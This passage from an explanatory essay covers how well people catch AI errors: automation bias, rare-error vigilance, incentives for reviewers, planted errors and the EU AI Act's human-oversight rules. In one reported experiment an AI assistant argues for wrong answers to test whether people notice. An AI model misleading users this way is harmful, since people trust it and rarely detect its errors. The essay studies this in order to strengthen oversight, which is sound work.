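With help, people gained 48 correct answers where Sonnet was right and lost 56 where it was wrong. The total fell by only 8, but the committee lost nearly half of its corrections of Sonnet's errors. The committee with help was also slightly less accurate than Sonnet alone.

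In the second kind of help, Google's Gemini split each task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers. When people judged detailed plans for an agent, they recognised fewer of the unsafe plans with either kind of help, but approved more of the safe ones.

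The drop may partly reflect poor advice. The assistants could not search the web, but on two sets of factual questions the models they were compared with could. On one of those sets, people's accuracy was 26.3 percentage points lower with Sonnet's help. Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons do not show that the help caused the differences. A committee of three can behave differently from one person working alone, and the online workers were not necessarily experts in the tasks.

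The researchers also chose tasks on which models scored below 70%. An office worker will usually have an AI that is right far more often, so following its advice will do less harm on average. But we can't tell from the AI's higher accuracy whether the worker will catch its remaining errors.

Earlier experiments had similar results. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 studies of people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Compared with the better of the two alone, combinations also did worse on decisions and relatively well on creating content. The studies date from 2020 to 2023, so most of them tested much weaker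 AI than today's. If the pattern still holds, people's corrections will do more harm than good on more tasks as models improve.

People are more likely to accept a wrong answer when AI states it confidently. The Conway Daily Sun describes three Wharton School experiments in which 1,372 participants accepted the AI's confident wrong answers 73% of the time. Using AI also made them more confident in those answers. The doctors and radiologists described earlier made similar mistakes in their own fields when given wrong advice.

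### Assistants that are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people notice an assistant that misleads them every time. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI for up to five minutes each and could change their answers.

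In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants had learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time in the fifth conversation, compared with 21% for an AI that had always been wrong.

Without that feedback, the AI's record made no reliable difference to how often it persuaded people. The AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right 38%. Participants trusted the AI from the start rather than building up trust gradually, and they lost trust only when they saw that it was wrong.

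The questions were hard enough that students in a trial run got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants often had no knowledge to test the AI's arguments against. People who use AI in their own field should do better. But people often consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer, and many never learn whether it was right. A firm finds out that it overpaid a supplier when its accounts don't balance, but it may never learn that an AI's summary of a market report left out the most important risk.

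### Why careful people miss errors

Errors are easier to miss when they are rare. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026, republished by the Kansas Press Association), the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh compares checking AI with airport security, where inspectors who almost never see a weapon come to assume there isn't one. The evidence comes from a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

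As the AI improves, fewer errors get past reviewers, but that number falls more slowly than the AI's error rate. In 10,000 images, the first group would miss 350 of 5,000 targets and the second 30 of 100. Someone who assumed that the first group's catch rate would hold for the second would expect only seven misses. If text reviewers behave similarly, a firm should test them with about as many errors as they meet in their normal work.

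The economists Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon have argued that keeping people alert also becomes more expensive as errors become rarer. Suppose careful checking takes effort worth $3 per output and catches 80% of errors, and the employer can see only whether an output later causes trouble. The employer could pay a bonus for each output that causes none. If 10% of outputs are wrong, checking raises the worker's chance of earning the bonus by 8 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $37.50 to make checking worthwhile. If 1% are wrong, checking raises that chance by only 0.8 points, so the bonus has to be at least $375, and the employer would have to pay it on nearly every output.

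Paying for each error caught avoids this problem. The bonus would still be $375 at a 1% error rate, but the employer would pay it on only one output in 125, an average of $3 per output. The worker would earn nothing on the other 124, however carefully they checked, and the employer would have to confirm that each reported error was real.

Feigh adds that it is hard to know when to stop checking. A writer can usually tell when an email is finished, but someone checking an AI's email does not know whether it contains an error, where it might be or what it would look like. They may check for ten more minutes and find that everything was correct, which feels like wasted time. If they do find an error, they have to correct it and check again. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix an error when fixing it took more work, which may help explain why so many workers use answers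 they suspect are wrong.

Skipping a check can also be sensible for a worker who bears little of the loss from an error, as Huang and colleagues' model showed. Better information about errors would not change that worker's behaviour.

### Telling people to be careful

Most chatbots display a reminder that they can make mistakes. People in the Google survey mostly knew this already and disliked being told again. They preferred wording that told them to double-check the results, and some wanted to know how. The survey measured which phrases people liked, so it can't show whether any phrase leads people to check more.

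Explanations don't reliably help people catch errors either. Feigh cites a study in which an AI's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people saw a list of several answers with reasons for them. On one test of deception, when the assistant's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of those who chose from the list picked the right one.

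### Making people answer first

A person who answers before seeing the AI's answer can't be influenced by it. In the example of 1,000 items, answering first could preserve the 56 corrections that committees lost when they had help, if people kept those corrections after seeing the AI's answer.

Someone would then have to settle the disagreements. On about 282 of the 1,000 items, only one of the two, the committee or Sonnet, was right. Always choosing the correct answer on those items would raise accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried to choose between the two answers automatically, mostly by comparing how confident each side was. Across 260 combinations of tasks, models and methods, even the best-performing rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than using only the better source. They did not test answering first but suggest it for future work.

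In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before accepting AI advice. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. Staff may therefore try to avoid using them.

The larger obstacle is cost. Answering first suits quick decisions, such as whether an expense claim breaks the rules. But for the price quotes in the earlier example, a firm would spend $60 to have each quote written by hand, only to check one the AI had already written. The firm could instead do this for a small random sample, or ask staff to write down only the figure they expect before they open the draft.

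### Showing sources

Sources give people something to check other than the AI's own argument. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when it gave them search results and evidence without its verdict. Withholding the verdict may matter because it leaves people to draw their own conclusion.

Commercial tools usually show the answer first and the sources underneath. The AI company Oumi tested AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, for the New York Times. According to the Conway Daily Sun, the summaries were accurate in 91% of 4,326 searches, up from 85% with an earlier model. But in 56% of them the cited source did not support the answer, up from 37% a year earlier.

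Links can therefore make an answer look better supported than it is. But a source that doesn't support the claim is only weak evidence of an error. Only 9% of the answers were wrong, so at least five in six of those with an unsupportive source must have been right. Readers who often find unsupportive sources behind correct answers may stop opening the links. Sources would be more useful if the AI quoted the exact sentence it relied on. A program could then confirm that the sentence appears in the source, and a person could judge in seconds whether it supports the claim.

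### Asking a second AI

Checking with a second AI is cheap and avoids human boredom, but the second AI tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Shi and colleagues measured how strongly errors coincided on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always occur together. The figure was 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 for people paired with either model. On the test items, someone who always chose the right answer when either model gave it would reach 74.9% accuracy, compared with 78% to 79% for a person and a model.

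A person therefore adds more new information than a second model does, even though the people in the study were slightly less accurate than either model. But this applies only to people who judged the items without help. A manager who asks two chatbots and accepts their shared answer gets neither benefit.

### Planting known errors

Bara suggests planting errors to measure the catch rate. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 invoices a week, of which two contain a real error. If the firm adds eight invoices a week with planted errors, the share of invoices with errors rises from 1% to about 5%. After 12 weeks, the reviewer has checked 96 planted errors, enough for the firm to estimate the catch rate to within about ten percentage points.

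Planting errors can also improve the catch rate. It gives reviewers the feedback that participants needed in the experiments on misleading assistants, and the employer can pay reviewers for finding the planted errors because it knows they are real. In later experiments, Wolfe's group found that most attempts to reduce misses of rare targets failed, but a short burst of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people miss fewer when targets became rare again.

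Planting errors has risks. Before anyone pays an invoice, the firm must remove any planted errors that the reviewer missed. Reviewers who see more errors may also raise more false alarms. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the AI's real ones. If the firm types an extra zero into some amounts while the AI's real mistake is to apply an expired discount, reviewers may find nearly all the planted errors and none of the real ones. Copying the AI's past mistakes is safer, though it leaves out the kinds that nobody has noticed.

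### Laws that require human oversight

Some laws depend on people being able to do this work. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It requires oversight by people who can monitor a system and detect and address anomalies, as Naito (2026) explains in *Flow-by-Flow*. These people must also be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

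The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. Awareness may not be enough. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors misled even doctors trained in AI.

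A reviewer may also have too little time. Naito argues that real review is possible only if reviewers have at least as much time as all the outputs together need. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. This is a theoretical argument about fields where anyone can submit work, such as patents and court filings. A hospital that controls its own caseload may be able to keep up. But there is evidence that hurried review is worse. When a promotion leaves patent examiners with less time per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

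An overloaded organisation may not notice that its checks are failing. Suppose reviewers handle 1,000 outputs a month, 5% of which are wrong, and catch 80% of the errors. They catch 40 and miss 10. If the volume doubles and the rushed reviewers catch only 40% of the errors, they miss 60 but still catch 40, so the monthly report of errors caught looks the same.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people can't do what most of them require. The policies then create a false sense of security, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who approves its decisions, and that official takes the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

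Green's objection is strongest where the law treats the presence of a reviewer as proof of safety. It is weaker when applied to the power to stop a system, which is useful even if the overseer misses most individual errors. An official who learns from complaints that a hiring tool rejects every applicant with a foreign degree can switch it off, even after missing the first hundred cases. Some reviewers also catch many errors, as the unaided committees did.

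Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that people can oversee it properly before relying on them to do so. For a hiring tool, the agency could test reviewers on past applications where some of the AI's recommendations are known to be wrong, with a realistic error rate and the usual time for each application. If the reviewers approve most of the mistakes, the agency would have to change the tool, the workload or the task before using the tool on real applicants.

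Ordinary workplaces are further from this standard. In the law firm's survey, 51% of workers thought they would be personally legally responsible if they acted on a wrong AI answer and it caused financial harm, but only 22% said their employer had a written policy requiring them to verify AI output before using it. Feigh argues that employers who hold workers accountable for AI-assisted work must also give them the time, training and authority to check it.
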